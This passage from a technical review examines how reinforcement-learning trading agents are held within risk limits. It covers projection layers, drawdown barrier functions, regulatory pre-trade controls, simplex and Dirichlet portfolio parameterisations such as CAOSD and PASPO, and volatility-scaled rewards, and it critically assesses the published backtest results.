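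The projection enforces the same formula that counts the breaches, so recording zero breaches shows that the software works, but not whether the budget prevents large losses. In the same study, a simple equally weighted portfolio never exceeded the budget and still had a drawdown of 36.9 per cent. For a portfolio weighted by inverse volatility, the projection removed the few breaches, but the maximum drawdown rose slightly, from 36.0 to 36.4 per cent.

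The loss budget also has a loophole, because it is never lower than 103 per cent of the worst-case loss on the previous day's portfolio. This rule is meant to prevent sudden liquidations, but if conditions stay the same, it lets an agent raise its worst-case loss by 3 per cent a day and double it in 24 trading days without a breach, as far as its other caps allow. It is unclear whether the agent learned to do this. The rule may explain why the gate changed 21 per cent of proposals when the agent without the gate was over budget on only 4 per cent of days. Once the gate reduces the portfolio's risk, the minimum budget for the next day is lower too. When no portfolio satisfies every limit, which seems most likely in a crisis, the program loosens the limits, doubling the loss budget as a last step, before it resorts to a defensive portfolio.

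### Projecting onto a drawdown limit

Orra, Choudhary and Thakur (2026), in *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a control barrier function, a device from control engineering that lets a system approach a limit only gradually. Let $B_t$ be the maximum permitted drawdown minus the current one. The layer requires

$$B_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,B_t$$

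so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the agent may use up at most half of the remaining room in a day. Since $B_{t+1}$ depends on the next day's prices, the layer predicts them pessimistically. It assumes that every share returns its recent average minus $\kappa$ standard deviations, and it projects any trade that would fail the test under those prices.

Suppose the drawdown limit is 20 per cent and an account that peaked at 100 stands at 90, all of it in shares with an average return of zero and a daily volatility of 1 per cent. With $\kappa = 2$, the predicted value is 88.2, a drawdown of 11.8 per cent. The condition allows up to 15 per cent, so the trade passes. If the shares then fall 12 per cent, the account drops to 79.2 and breaches the limit. Assuming that all shares fall together protects a long-only portfolio against errors in the estimated correlations, but not against a fall much larger than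 would be expected from recent volatility.

Orra and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate a blend of five trading strategies and then refined it with PPO, with the projection active throughout. They tested it on 30 shares in each of four markets from January 2024 to September 2025:

| Market | Maximum drawdown, plain PPO | Maximum drawdown, with imitation and projection |
|---|---|---|
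| United States | 16.2% | 18.0% |
| United Kingdom | 13.5% | 11.4% |
| India | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Taiwan | 26.5% | 28.4% |

The new agent earned much more than plain PPO in all four markets. In the United States, for example, its cumulative return was 54 per cent, against 36 per cent for PPO. But its drawdown was larger in two of the markets, which hardly supports the conclusion that explicit risk control limited drawdowns. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the projection, because the agents were trained differently too.

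Hedging agents can use the same device. In *Tail-Safe Hedging*, Zhang (2025) combined it with limits on positions and trading speed, and with a no-trade band. The layer records which limit bound and by how much it changed the trade, so risk managers can audit it. Zhang reports no violations of hard limits in synthetic markets whenever the projection could be solved without relaxing a limit (zero slack). That condition comes close to assuming the result, and a firm would need to know how often it fails in a turbulent market. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (2025) writes even a CVaR limit as a linear inequality in each day's projection, which makes the problem easy to solve but does not reduce the uncertainty in CVaR.

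### Controls that reject orders

Trading firms also run pre-trade controls on orders after they leave the policy, and these usually reject a forbidden order instead of changing it to a permitted one. In the earlier example, an agent holds 80 contracts under a cap of 100 and tries to buy 30. A projection layer reduces the order to 20, while a pre-trade control rejects the whole order.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they duplicate earlier orders. The broker must generally keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control, so a projection layer inside a customer's policy cannot replace them.

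Article 17 of the EU's MiFID II directive requires firms that trade by algorithm to have effective risk controls. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 lists these controls, which include price collars, maximum order values and volumes, and a maximum number of messages to the exchange. It also requires a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a member of staff switches it back on.

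Most of these are action limits. Zarei and colleagues cite a different American rule, Rule 18f-4, which uses value at risk to limit the leverage that funds take on through derivatives. Compliance with that rule depends on an estimate of value at risk, which has the weaknesses described above.

An agent that never had an order rejected in training may respond badly when one is. Suppose it tries to buy a million dollars of one stock and sell short a million dollars of a similar one, and a control rejects the short sale. The agent now holds a million dollars of unhedged stock, although every order that reached the market was within its limits. A policy that cannot observe the rejection may also send the same order repeatedly until it reaches the message limit.

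The simulator should therefore apply the firm's actual controls, leave the position unchanged after a rejection, and show the agent its true holdings and remaining room under its limits. PPO can learn from this without a gradient through the controls, but the task is harder than with projection because an order even slightly over the limit is rejected in full. Suppose the agent has room to buy 20 contracts, and exploration noise has a standard deviation of 5. If it aims at 20, half its orders are rejected and it buys 8 contracts on average. Its best target is about 14.5, which buys an average of 11.4. Developers should expect such an agent to stay well below its limits until the noise shrinks.

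Training against rejections can also teach an agent to get around them. If the only control is a maximum of 20 contracts per order, an agent that profits from buying 40 can learn to send two orders. Splitting orders is normal practice, but it means a firm can't rely on the order cap to limit the agent's total position, so the simulator and the live system both need a limit on the total.

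## How do simplex parameterisations build allocation limits into the policy?

A simplex parameterisation turns the network's output into permitted portfolio weights, so no later step has to correct or reject them. The simplest version guarantees only that the weights are non-negative and sum to one. More complex versions also enforce limits on groups of assets, such as a cap on one industry.

### Softmax weights

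The usual method is softmax. The network gives each asset a score $x_i$, which can be any number, and the weight is

$$w_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

A softmax turns the agent's score for each asset into a portfolio weight by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent. The weights are always positive and add up to one, so the agent can neither sell short nor borrow. If cash is one of the assets, the agent can reduce its risk by raising the score for cash.

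Softmax also never gives an asset a weight of exactly zero. Scores of 10, 0 and 0 put 99.99 per cent of a million-dollar account into the first asset and leave about 45 dollars in each of the others, so the agent can't close a position completely unless the program drops tiny holdings. The same example shows that softmax doesn't enforce diversification.

*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, 2026) uses a map that allows zero weights. It clips each raw output to the range from 0 to 1 and divides by the sum, so outputs of 1.4, 0.3 and −0.2 become weights of 76.9, 23.1 and 0 per cent. Clipping has zero slope outside the range, which could trap the policy in a single asset, so the researchers ignore the clip when they compute that part of the gradient.

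Short positions need a second simplex. Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Distributional Portfolio Optimization (DPO)*, combines a portfolio of purchases $w^+$ with a portfolio of short sales $w^-$, drawn from separate lists of assets:

$$w = (1+q)\,w^+ - q\,w^-$$

With $q = 0.3$, the account is 130 per cent long and 30 per cent short. The weights still sum to one, and the long and short positions always total $1+2q$, so a cap on $q$ is also a hard cap on leverage.

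### Dirichlet policies and exploration

During training the agent has to try different weights. One way is to add normal noise to the scores before applying softmax, which gives the weights a logistic-normal distribution. Another is to draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which generalises the beta distribution to several weights that sum to one. The network outputs a positive number $\alpha_i$ for each asset. With $\alpha_0$ for their total, the mean and variance of each weight are

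$$\mathbb{E}[w_i] = \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(w_i) = \frac{\alpha_i(\alpha_0-\alpha_i)}{\alpha_0^2(\alpha_0+1)}$$

Dirichlet parameters of 6, 3 and 1 give average weights of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, and the first weight has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Parameters of 60, 30 and 10 give the same averages but cut that standard deviation to 5 points. The agent can therefore raise all the parameters in proportion to explore less as it learns.

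The Dirichlet method explores small holdings more widely than adding normal noise to the scores. Suppose a policy averages 50, 49 and 1 per cent in three assets. With Dirichlet parameters of 50, 49 and 1, the first weight has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points and the last has one of 1 point. If independent normal noise in the scores varies the first weight by the same 5 points, it varies the last by only about 0.17 points. The Dirichlet agent is therefore more likely to discover that it should own more of an asset it has almost stopped holding.

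However, any two Dirichlet weights are negatively correlated, a limitation that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. This means an agent can't easily explore using cash to buy two bank shares together. Normally distributed noise allows this if the two banks' scores share part of their noise.

With softmax over normal noise, as with clipping, the policy gradient stays unbiased if the program records the raw scores and treats softmax as part of the environment. Tian, Han and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Prescriptive Dirichlet Power Allocation Policy with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that softmax also biases training, because many sets of scores produce the same weights. Adding 5 to every score, for example, leaves the weights unchanged. But these redundant scores only add noise to the gradient. An entropy bonus does need a correction, as with tanh.

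*Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2025) fixes one score at zero so that each set of weights corresponds to exactly one set of scores.

Experiments have given conflicting results on which distribution learns better. Tian and colleagues divided a power load among simulated batteries, and their Dirichlet version of SAC learned faster and performed better than the original across three random seeds. Cheridito and Weiss trained agents to sell an asset in a simulated order book, dividing the remaining stock among immediate sales, waiting orders at several prices and a reserve. Their Dirichlet policy did worse than the logistic-normal one even after extensive tuning. Neither task is portfolio selection, so the choice probably needs testing for each application.

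Drawing portfolio weights at random has little use once training ends. Noguer i Alonso proves that if the draw is independent of returns, a risk-averse investor does at least as well by holding the average portfolio. If the limits are linear, the average of permitted portfolios is also permitted, so switching to it cannot cause a breach.

A policy whose average action obeys a limit can still sample actions that break it. *Optimal portfolio and consumption under no-shorting constraints* (2026) keeps the mean of a normal policy non-negative but allows individual draws to go negative during training. If the mean weight is 5 per cent and the standard deviation is 10 points, about 31 per cent of draws are short positions. These draws are harmless in a simulator, and the deployed policy uses the mean. However, an agent that continued to explore with real money would break the no-shorting rule.

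### Group limits as separate budgets

Softmax and Dirichlet policies do not enforce a limit on a group of assets. In *Simplex Decomposition for Portfolio Allocation Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, Winkel, Strauß and colleagues (2023) build one or two such limits into the policy with a method called CAOSD, which divides the money into budgets and lets the agent allocate each budget freely among certain assets.

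Their example has five assets. At least 30 per cent must go to assets 1 and 3, and at least 50 per cent to assets 2 and 4. CAOSD therefore creates a 30 per cent budget for the first pair, a 50 per cent budget for the second and a 20 per cent budget that the agent can spend on any of the five. One possible result is:

| Budget | Asset 1 | Asset 2 | Asset 3 | Asset 4 | Asset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
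| 30% for assets 1 and 3 | 20% | – | 10% | – | – |
| 50% for assets 2 and 4 | – | 40% | – | 10% | – |
| 20% for any asset | 5% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 10% |
| Final weight | 25% | 40% | 10% | 15% | 10% |

The pairs end up with 35 and 55 per cent. They cannot fall below 30 and 50 per cent however the budgets are divided, and every permitted portfolio can be produced by at least one division. The method also handles caps, because capping fossil-fuel companies at 15 per cent is the same as requiring at least 85 per cent in everything else.

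Overlapping groups need a fourth budget. Suppose at least 70 per cent of the portfolio must go to technology companies and at least 60 per cent to American companies. These minimums add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent must go to companies that are both, and CAOSD sets that budget first. It then gives the agent 40 per cent to allocate among any technology companies. If 10 of those 40 points go to American companies, the American total is 40 per cent, so the next budget assigns the missing 20 per cent to American companies. The agent can allocate the last 10 per cent freely.

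The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution for each budget in turn, using the earlier draws as input. PPO can train the whole sequence because the sequence's probability is the product of each draw's probability given the earlier draws.

Winkel and colleagues compared CAOSD with three methods that penalise breaches during training (RCPO, IPO and P3O) and with random permitted allocations. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which switches between unobserved market states, to monthly Nasdaq-100 prices from 2010 to 2020 and trained the agents on paths drawn from it. The agents divided money among 12 shares and cash. The researchers repeated this for 100 random pairs of limits and then ran a backtest on the prices of 2021. The mean annual returns, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets, were:

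| Method | Simulation | 2021 backtest |
|---|---|---|
| CAOSD | 32.7% (31.9–33.5) | 55.2% (52.2–58.2) |
| P3O | 30.5% (29.6–31.4) | 52.2% (49.2–55.2) |
| RCPO | 29.2% (28.4–29.9) | 49.7% (47.4–52.1) |
| IPO | 21.2% (20.7–21.7) | 35.0% (33.4–36.5) |
| Random permitted allocations | 20.9% (20.1–21.7) | 33.3% (31.1–35.5) |

CAOSD's lead in simulation is convincing. In the backtest, its interval overlaps P3O's, but the difference could still be real because both methods faced the same 100 pairs of limits. Winkel and colleagues do not report the paired comparison that would show whether it is. The intervals also measure only how results vary across pairs of limits. All 100 backtests used the same year of prices, so the intervals do not show how the methods would rank in another year.

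Much of the high returns came from the market and the choice of shares. Even random allocations returned 33.3 per cent in 2021. The researchers drew the shares from 35 companies that had stayed in the index since January 2010, so the sample excludes any that failed or shrank enough to be dropped.

The reward was the portfolio's return after trading costs, with no penalty for risk. Trading costs aside, the best policy for such a reward puts each budget entirely into the asset with the highest expected return, so only the limits produce any diversification. The agent's choice within each budget depends on the simulator's average returns, which are as unreliable as the drift in a hedging simulator. The agent can therefore exploit errors in those averages while obeying both limits.

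### PASPO: one asset at a time

CAOSD stops at two limits because more groups can overlap in many more ways. Winkel and colleagues' later method, PASPO, handles any number of linear limits by choosing the weights one after another. For each asset it takes these steps:

1. Find the smallest and largest weight that the asset can have while leaving at least one permitted choice for the remaining assets. Each of these is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve reliably.
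2. Draw a number between 0 and 1 from a beta distribution whose parameters come from the network, and stretch it to fill the interval.
3. Fix that weight, subtract its contribution from every limit, and move to the next asset.

Suppose there are three assets, with the second capped at 70 per cent and the third at 60. The policy can draw any weight from 0 to 100 per cent for the first. If it draws 30, the other two must share 70, and because the third can hold at most 60, the second must hold between 10 and 70. If the policy then draws 50 for the second, the third gets the remaining 20.

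The process can always complete a permitted portfolio because the permitted set is convex, so every weight between the two extremes belongs to at least one such portfolio. The result also needs no correction, so the program evaluates the probability of the portfolio it actually trades. This avoids the problem with projection, where many proposals lead to the same trade.

Without an adjustment, the earlier assets would receive too much. With seven assets, no extra limits and every draw uniform over its interval, the first asset gets 50 per cent on average, the second 25, the third 12.5, and the last two about 1.6 each. An agent that starts this way rarely tries large holdings in the later assets and may never learn that they are good investments.

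To correct this, PASPO first draws portfolios uniformly from the whole permitted set. It then finds where each weight fell within its interval, fits a beta distribution to those positions and uses the fitted parameters as the network's starting point. With seven unrestricted assets, the right starting distribution for the first weight has parameters 1 and 6, which gives an average of one-seventh. On an artificial task, agents without the correction learned more slowly and settled on worse policies. Reversing the order of the assets made no significant difference to agents that had the correction.

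PASPO finds its uniform portfolios by sampling from the full simplex and discarding those that break a limit, which becomes slow when the limits are tight. Trading is also slow, because each decision for a 13-asset portfolio requires solving up to 24 linear programs. Winkel and colleagues say the method struggles with very many assets.

The experiments compared PASPO with the projection layer OptLayer and with five methods that use soft constraints. The tasks were a portfolio of 12 Nasdaq shares and cash under five limits, the sharing of computing jobs among nine servers, and an artificial task with seven weights and 611 limits. Only PASPO and OptLayer never broke a limit. PASPO also earned more reward than all the other methods and learned faster.

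OptLayer did not break the allocation limits either, so PASPO's advantage over it must come from learning better under them. This is plausibly because PASPO's actions need no correction, but PASPO also has a separate small network for each asset, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of that extra capacity.

Winkel and colleagues tested the portfolio agents only in simulation. They fitted another hidden Markov model to prices from 2011 to 2021 and evaluated the agents on 200 paths drawn from the same model. The test shows which method optimises best in that simulated market, but that method may also be better at exploiting the model's errors.

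### Permitted weights and portfolio risk

The guarantee applies to the weights when the policy chooses them, and to the limits as written. Some of PASPO's portfolio limits use company data, such as a minimum dividend yield. The paper's data list Adobe's 2021 yield as 2.28 per cent, although Adobe paid no dividend that year. An agent required to earn a minimum yield could therefore satisfy the formula by buying Adobe shares and receive no dividends from them.

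Turning weights into orders can also break a limit, because traders often have to buy whole units. *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Cheridito and Weiss, 2026) rounds each allocation down and then gives the remaining units to the allocations with the largest fractional parts. Suppose an account will buy ten units, and three of its six assets belong to a group with a 30 per cent cap. Weights of 16, 7 and 7 per cent in that group and 24, 23 and 23 per cent in the others put the group exactly at its cap. After rounding, the group has 2, 1 and 1 units, or 40 per cent of the total. The program should check limits again after rounding.

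Cheridito and Weiss's market maker also shows that a simplex can leave the main risk, inventory, without a limit. Its weights divide a fixed number of units among buy and sell orders at each step, so the agent can never order more than that number at once, but its inventory can grow by that number every step. With ten units a step, it could hold 200 after 20 steps. Only a penalty in the reward discourages this until trading ends and the program sells the excess.

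A simplex removes some important risks from an ordinary portfolio, because an account with no debts or short positions cannot lose more than it contains. But, as with a capped position, the portfolio's risk can rise sharply while its weights stay the same.

Xue and Ye's Dirichlet policies had the same weakness in a backtest. They trained agents on about 20 years of S&P 500 data and tested them from 2020 to 2025, with trading costs of 5 basis points. The PPO agent returned 14.6 per cent a year, compared with 12.9 per cent for an equal-weight buy-and-hold portfolio, and its Sharpe ratio was 0.73 against 0.66. But its maximum drawdown was 38.0 per cent, almost the same as the benchmark's 37.8 per cent, even though the agent could have moved into cash at any time.

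The Dirichlet distribution may make a large shift into cash hard to learn. Suppose cash and each of 390 shares start with a parameter of about 0.7, so that cash averages a quarter of one per cent of the account. To hold half the account in cash, the agent must either raise cash's parameter to about 270 or push every share's parameter close to zero, which makes its sampled portfolios erratic.

The higher return is weak evidence for Dirichlet policies. Xue and Ye used one random seed and did not test a softmax policy. A tuned version had a Sharpe ratio of 0.78, but they chose its settings by its results on the test data. They say their data cover all historical members of the index, but the data contain only 482 companies, fewer than the index holds on a single day. Some former members must be missing, and if those are mostly companies that failed, the returns of the agent and the benchmark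 are both too high.

Yıldız and colleagues measured the difference between producing valid weights and following an investor's rules. Their agents divided money among ten funds that hold shares, bonds and commodities. A written mandate set six limits that changed with the state of the market, which a hidden Markov model classified each day as bull, bear or crisis. For example, shares could make up at most 80 per cent of the portfolio in a bull market and 30 per cent in a crisis. One version of PPO subtracted a penalty from the reward for each breach. Another drew eight portfolios from the current policy at each step, estimated the probability $\hat P$ that they satisfied the mandate, and added $-\lambda\log\hat P$ to the training loss.

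These are the results from 2021 to May 2026, averaged over five seeds for the trained agents:

| Portfolio | Days in breach | Total return | Sharpe ratio | Maximum drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 96.2% | 116% | 0.76 | 32.2% |
| PPO that observes the market state | 97.9% | 92% | 0.69 | 29.4% |
| PPO with a penalty in the reward | 33.4% | 59% | 0.74 | 22.9% |
| PPO with the mandate in its objective | 4.8% | 40% | 0.60 | 25.4% |
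| Equal weights | 7.2% | 70% | 0.88 | 20.2% |
| Equal weights, adjusted to fit the mandate | 0.0% | 58% | 0.80 | 21.1% |

Every portfolio in the table had non-negative weights that summed to one every day. The two unconstrained agents still broke the mandate almost constantly, and they exceeded its concentration limit on 61 to 87 per cent of days. Observing the market state did not help, because nothing in their reward encouraged compliance.

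The extra term is still a soft constraint, and it failed most often on crisis days, when the mandate mattered most, with breaches on about a quarter of the 97. A method like PASPO could guarantee five of the six limits if the program supplied the limits for the current market state. It could not guarantee the sixth, a cap on the sum of the squared weights, because that limit is not linear. Even full compliance would depend on the market classification, since the breach count used the same daily label that selected the limits. If the model recognised a crisis late, the count would miss any breaches of the crisis limits before then.

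The agent with the mandate in its objective broke the rules on far fewer days than the one with a penalty, but its average drawdown was slightly larger, by an amount within the variation between seeds. Neither agent matched the Sharpe ratio of a simple rule that starts from equal weights and moves them into the permitted range. Yıldız and colleagues set trading costs to zero, so all the returns are somewhat optimistic, especially for the unconstrained agents, which traded far more.

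When the researchers loosened the mandate until one portfolio could satisfy it in all three market states, breaches fell to zero, but the agent almost stopped responding to the market. The difference in its average allocation to shares between market states shrank from 26 percentage points to 1, so it held nearly as much in shares during a crisis as in a bull market.

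## What do volatility-normalised rewards change?

A portfolio's risk can triple even if its weights stay the same. Volatility scaling adjusts the size of a position whenever the market's estimated volatility changes. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues took this method from trend-following strategies and built it into the reward of deep reinforcement-learning agents.

### The reward, term by term

Their reward extends the trading rule given at the start of this report:

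$$r_t = \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma_{t-1}}\,a_{t-1}\,(p_t-p_{t-1}) \;-\; c\,p_{t-1}\left|\frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma_{t-1}}\,a_{t-1}-\frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma_{t-2}}\,a_{t-2}\right|$$

The action $a$ still lies between −1 and 1, but the agent now holds $a\,\sigma^*/\sigma$ contracts, where $\sigma^*$ is the target volatility and $\sigma$ is the volatility estimated from past price changes. The estimate is an exponentially weighted standard deviation with a 60-day span, so recent days count for more. The first term of the reward is the profit on the scaled position, and the second is the cost of changing that position.

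Suppose a contract costs 1,000 dollars and typically moves 20 dollars a day, and the target daily move is 10 dollars. An action of 0.5 then buys a quarter of a contract, which earns 3 dollars if the price rises by 12. If the estimated daily move later falls to 10 dollars and the agent keeps choosing 0.5, the holding grows to half a contract, and the agent has to pay for the extra quarter.

Scaling rewards by volatility makes them comparable across contracts. Zhang and colleagues trained one network for each asset class, including one for 25 commodities. If one contract moves 20 dollars a day and another 20 cents, raw profits from the first are a hundred times as large, and the network would mostly learn to trade that one. After scaling, a full position in either contract typically gains or loses the same amount.

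Trading costs still differ between contracts after normalisation, because entering a full position costs $c\,p/\sigma$ times a typical day's gain or loss. Zhang and colleagues trained with a cost of 20 basis points, partly to discourage turnover. That is two-thirds of a typical day's movement for a bond contract that moves 0.3 per cent a day, but only a tenth for a commodity that moves 2 per cent.

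The other purpose is to hold less in turbulent markets. A design can adopt the first purpose without the second, as *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) does with agents that trade three cryptocurrencies hourly. The reward divides each net return by recent volatility, but the program does not scale the position. The position is always zero, half or all of the account, so the agent cannot borrow.

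However, the reward no longer matches the change in the account's value. Suppose the agent gains 0.5 per cent in an hour when volatility is 0.5 per cent, then loses 1.5 per cent in an hour when volatility is 2 per cent. The rewards are +1 and −0.75, which add up to +0.25, so the agent learns to repeat a pattern that loses about 1 per cent of the account. *Trading-R1* (2025), which trains a language model to trade, also normalises returns by volatility when it grades the model's decisions, so its grades can diverge from profits.

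Some of Aldridge and colleagues' agents, which also faced penalties for volatility and turnover, learned to hold nothing in two of the three currencies. The researchers attribute this to the strong volatility penalty. They did not train agents without the division by volatility, so its separate effect is unknown.

### Why this is not risk aversion

Zhang and colleagues describe their agent as a "risk-insensitive trader" because it maximises expected profit on the scaled position. Suppose two trades have expected scaled profits of 0.01 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Costs aside, the agent takes a full position in both, because a larger position always raises the expected reward. A trader who maximised expected profit minus half the variance would take 1 per cent of a full position in the first trade and 20 per cent in the second.

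Volatility scaling sets how much risk a full position carries but gives the agent no incentive to take less. Hanetho's gas-trading agents have that incentive because their reward subtracts a multiple of the variance of recent returns, although their positions are not scaled.

### Leverage in calm markets

Bounding the action by 1 limits the scaled position only to $\sigma^*/\sigma$, the ratio of target to estimated volatility. With a target of 10 per cent a year and an estimate of 2 per cent, a full position is five times the account. A currency pegged to the dollar could keep the estimate that low for years. If the peg then broke against the agent, it would lose five times as much as it would on a position equal to the account.

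A firm therefore needs a separate cap on the scaled position, in addition to any clipping or squashing of the raw action. *Forecast-to-Fill* (2025), a study of gold futures, uses

$$w = \min\left(2,\ \frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma}\right)$$

to prevent "runaway leverage" after a quiet spell. With its target of 15 per cent, the cap takes effect when forecast volatility falls below 7.5 per cent. This is a hard constraint on leverage, but the volatility target itself remains an outcome limit.

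### When volatility jumps

The cap does not help much if volatility jumps while the estimate is still low. Suppose the target is 10 per cent and the estimate is 5 per cent, so a full position is twice the account, which a cap of 2 allows. If true volatility jumps to 40 per cent, the position's volatility is 80 per cent, eight times the target.

A 60-day span gives each new day a weight of 2/61 and multiplies the old variance estimate by $d = 59/61$. If every squared return equals its expected value, the estimate after $n$ days satisfies

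$$\sigma_n^2 = 0.40^2 - \left(0.40^2-0.05^2\right)d^{\,n}$$

| Trading days after the jump | Estimated volatility | Full position | Its actual volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.00 | 80% |
| 1 | 9% | 1.14 | 46% |
| 8 | 20% | 0.50 | 20% |
| 24 | 30% | 0.33 | 13% |
| 60 | 37% | 0.27 | 11% |

Most of the excess risk disappears within two weeks, but a crash can cause large losses on the first day. If the price falls 10 per cent before the volatility estimate adjusts, an account holding a position worth twice its value loses 20 per cent.

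The estimate falls much more slowly than it rises. If true volatility rises from 10 to 40 per cent, the estimate reaches 20 per cent in about 7 trading days. When true volatility returns to 10 per cent after a long period at 40, the estimate takes about 48 trading days to fall to 20. The agent therefore keeps its positions too small for about two months after volatility has dropped, and may miss much of a rebound.

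A shorter span makes the estimate faster to react but noisier. With a span of 10 days, the estimate in the table's example would reach 20 per cent in less than two days. But even in a market with constant volatility and normal returns, its standard error would be about 22 per cent of the true value, compared with 9 per cent for a span of 60. The program would keep resizing positions in response to noise, and the agent would bear the trading costs.

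In a simulator with constant volatility, the volatility estimate is roughly right every day. The agent never experiences a jump in volatility, so it has no reason to learn to choose smaller actions after a quiet spell.

### The futures experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested their agents on 50 futures contracts from 2011 to 2019, retraining every five years on all earlier data. DQN and a basic policy-gradient method chose between fully short, no position and fully long, while A2C could choose any position in between. The researchers compared the agents with a strategy that always holds long positions and with two trend-following rules, one based on the sign of the past year's return and the other on MACD, an indicator based on moving averages.

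They reported results with and without a further layer of scaling, which adjusts the whole portfolio to a target volatility. The Sharpe ratios for all 50 contracts together, after costs, were:

| Strategy | With portfolio scaling | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 1.29 | 1.26 |
| A2C | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| Policy gradient | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Sign of past return | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| MACD rule | 0.09 | −0.08 |
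| Long only | 0.06 | −0.04 |

In equity indices, holding long positions did best, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.69 against 0.65 for DQN. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the strong upward trend in those years. Over nine years a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.33, so the gap is too small to mean much. DQN's lead over the trend rules is more impressive, although the backtest ignores market impact.

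Both columns keep the scaling of each contract, and the simple rules use it too, so none of these figures measures the effect of scaling the reward. Isolating that effect would require training one agent on scaled profits and another on raw profits, then testing both with the same method of sizing positions. Resizing the trades of one frozen policy would separately measure the effect of scaling positions.

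The extra layer of portfolio scaling did not clearly reduce drawdowns either. For DQN, the maximum drawdown was about 1.26 times the annual standard deviation with portfolio scaling and 1.23 times without it. These ratios use drawdowns calculated by dividing each annual return by its Calmar ratio (return over maximum drawdown), because the published drawdown column does not fit the other figures.

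Without portfolio scaling, A2C's fixed-income portfolio had an annual standard deviation of 1.35, compared with 0.94 for holding every contract fully long. An agent whose actions stay between −1 and 1 could hardly reach 1.35 with five bond contracts that tend to move together, so the figure may be a misprint, or the agent may have traded beyond its bound.

### Later work on learned strategies

Related research has mostly kept the scaling without testing it. *DeePM* (Wood, Roberts and Zohren, 2026) trained a network on 50 futures and also divided its positions by estimated volatility. The training directly follows the gradient of a risk-adjusted return, so the network is not a standard reinforcement-learning agent. In a backtest from 2010 to 2025, its risk-adjusted return after costs was about twice that of conventional trend-following.

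Wood and colleagues name four main reasons for this: lagged information from other markets, a map of economic links, the treatment of trading costs, and a penalty on the worst historical periods. They found the penalty most important for stability. Volatility scaling is not on the list, and the penalty's importance suggests that scaling alone had left the strategy exposed to bad periods.

Evidence conflicts on whether the portfolio layer helps learned strategies more than simple benchmarks. Lim, Zohren and Roberts (2019), in *Enhancing Time Series Momentum Strategies Using Deep Neural Networks*, found that it did between 1995 and 2015. In Zhang and colleagues' results, it raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.15 for the simple sign rule but by only 0.03 for DQN. The benefit probably depends on whether a strategy has already learned to hold less when markets are turbulent.

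### Volatility targeting without a learning agent

The effect of scaling positions is clearer in research on fixed strategies. *The Impact of Volatility Targeting* (Harvey, Hoyle and colleagues, 2018) tested volatility targeting on more than 60 assets, with data going back to 1926. For American shares, the Sharpe ratio rose from 0.40 to between 0.48 and 0.51. It also rose for corporate credit but hardly changed for currencies and commodities. Extreme returns became less common across the assets.

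Harvey and colleagues attribute the difference to the tendency of share prices to fall when volatility rises. Scaling therefore sells after losses and buys after gains, which amounts to trend-following, a historically profitable strategy. By contrast, American government bonds were calm but lost money from the 1960s to 1980, so scaling took large positions in a falling market and lowered the Sharpe ratio for the full period from 1963 to 2017.

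Hoyle and Shephard (2018), in *Volatility scaling's impact on the Sharpe ratio*, derive conditions under which scaling raises this ratio. In an example with two equally common market states, with volatilities of 10 and 30 per cent, scaling to 10 per cent volatility raises the Sharpe ratio from 0.27 to 0.40 if the expected return is 6 per cent in both states. If the expected return is instead 1 per cent in the calm state and 9 per cent in the turbulent one, scaling lowers the ratio from 0.22 to 0.20, because it cuts the position when expected return is highest relative to risk.

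Harvey and colleagues' results are weaker evidence on losses than they appear. They multiplied all returns by a constant, chosen afterwards so that each strategy hit its volatility target over the full period. Bongaerts, Kang and van Dijk (2020), in *Conditional Volatility Targeting*, object that no investor could have known that constant in advance. The constant leaves the Sharpe ratio largely unaffected, but it can hide how far a strategy's volatility exceeds its target.

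Bongaerts and colleagues repeated the test on ten national share markets from 1982 to 2019, using only information available at the time. They set each month's position from the previous month's volatility. The average Sharpe ratio rose by only 0.04, and realised volatility averaged 1.18 times the target. Maximum drawdown increased in four of the ten markets. Hong Kong was the worst case, with volatility at 1.57 times the target and a drawdown of 94 per cent instead of 59 per cent.

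If volatility were constant and returns were normally distributed, noise in a one-month estimate would account for an excess of only about 5 per cent. Much of the rest probably came from volatility rising after the strategy had set its position.

They then tried a version that scales the position only after unusually calm or turbulent months and never exceeds twice the original exposure. It reduced drawdowns in nine of the ten markets, by 6.6 percentage points on average across all ten, and its volatility averaged 0.98 times the target. The ordinary version had needed leverage of up to 5.5 for a strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers.

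High volatility predicted the next month's volatility much better than low volatility did, with average correlations of 0.52 and 0.23. This gives more reason to cut positions in turbulent markets than to enlarge them in calm ones. The new version also traded less often, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the cap.

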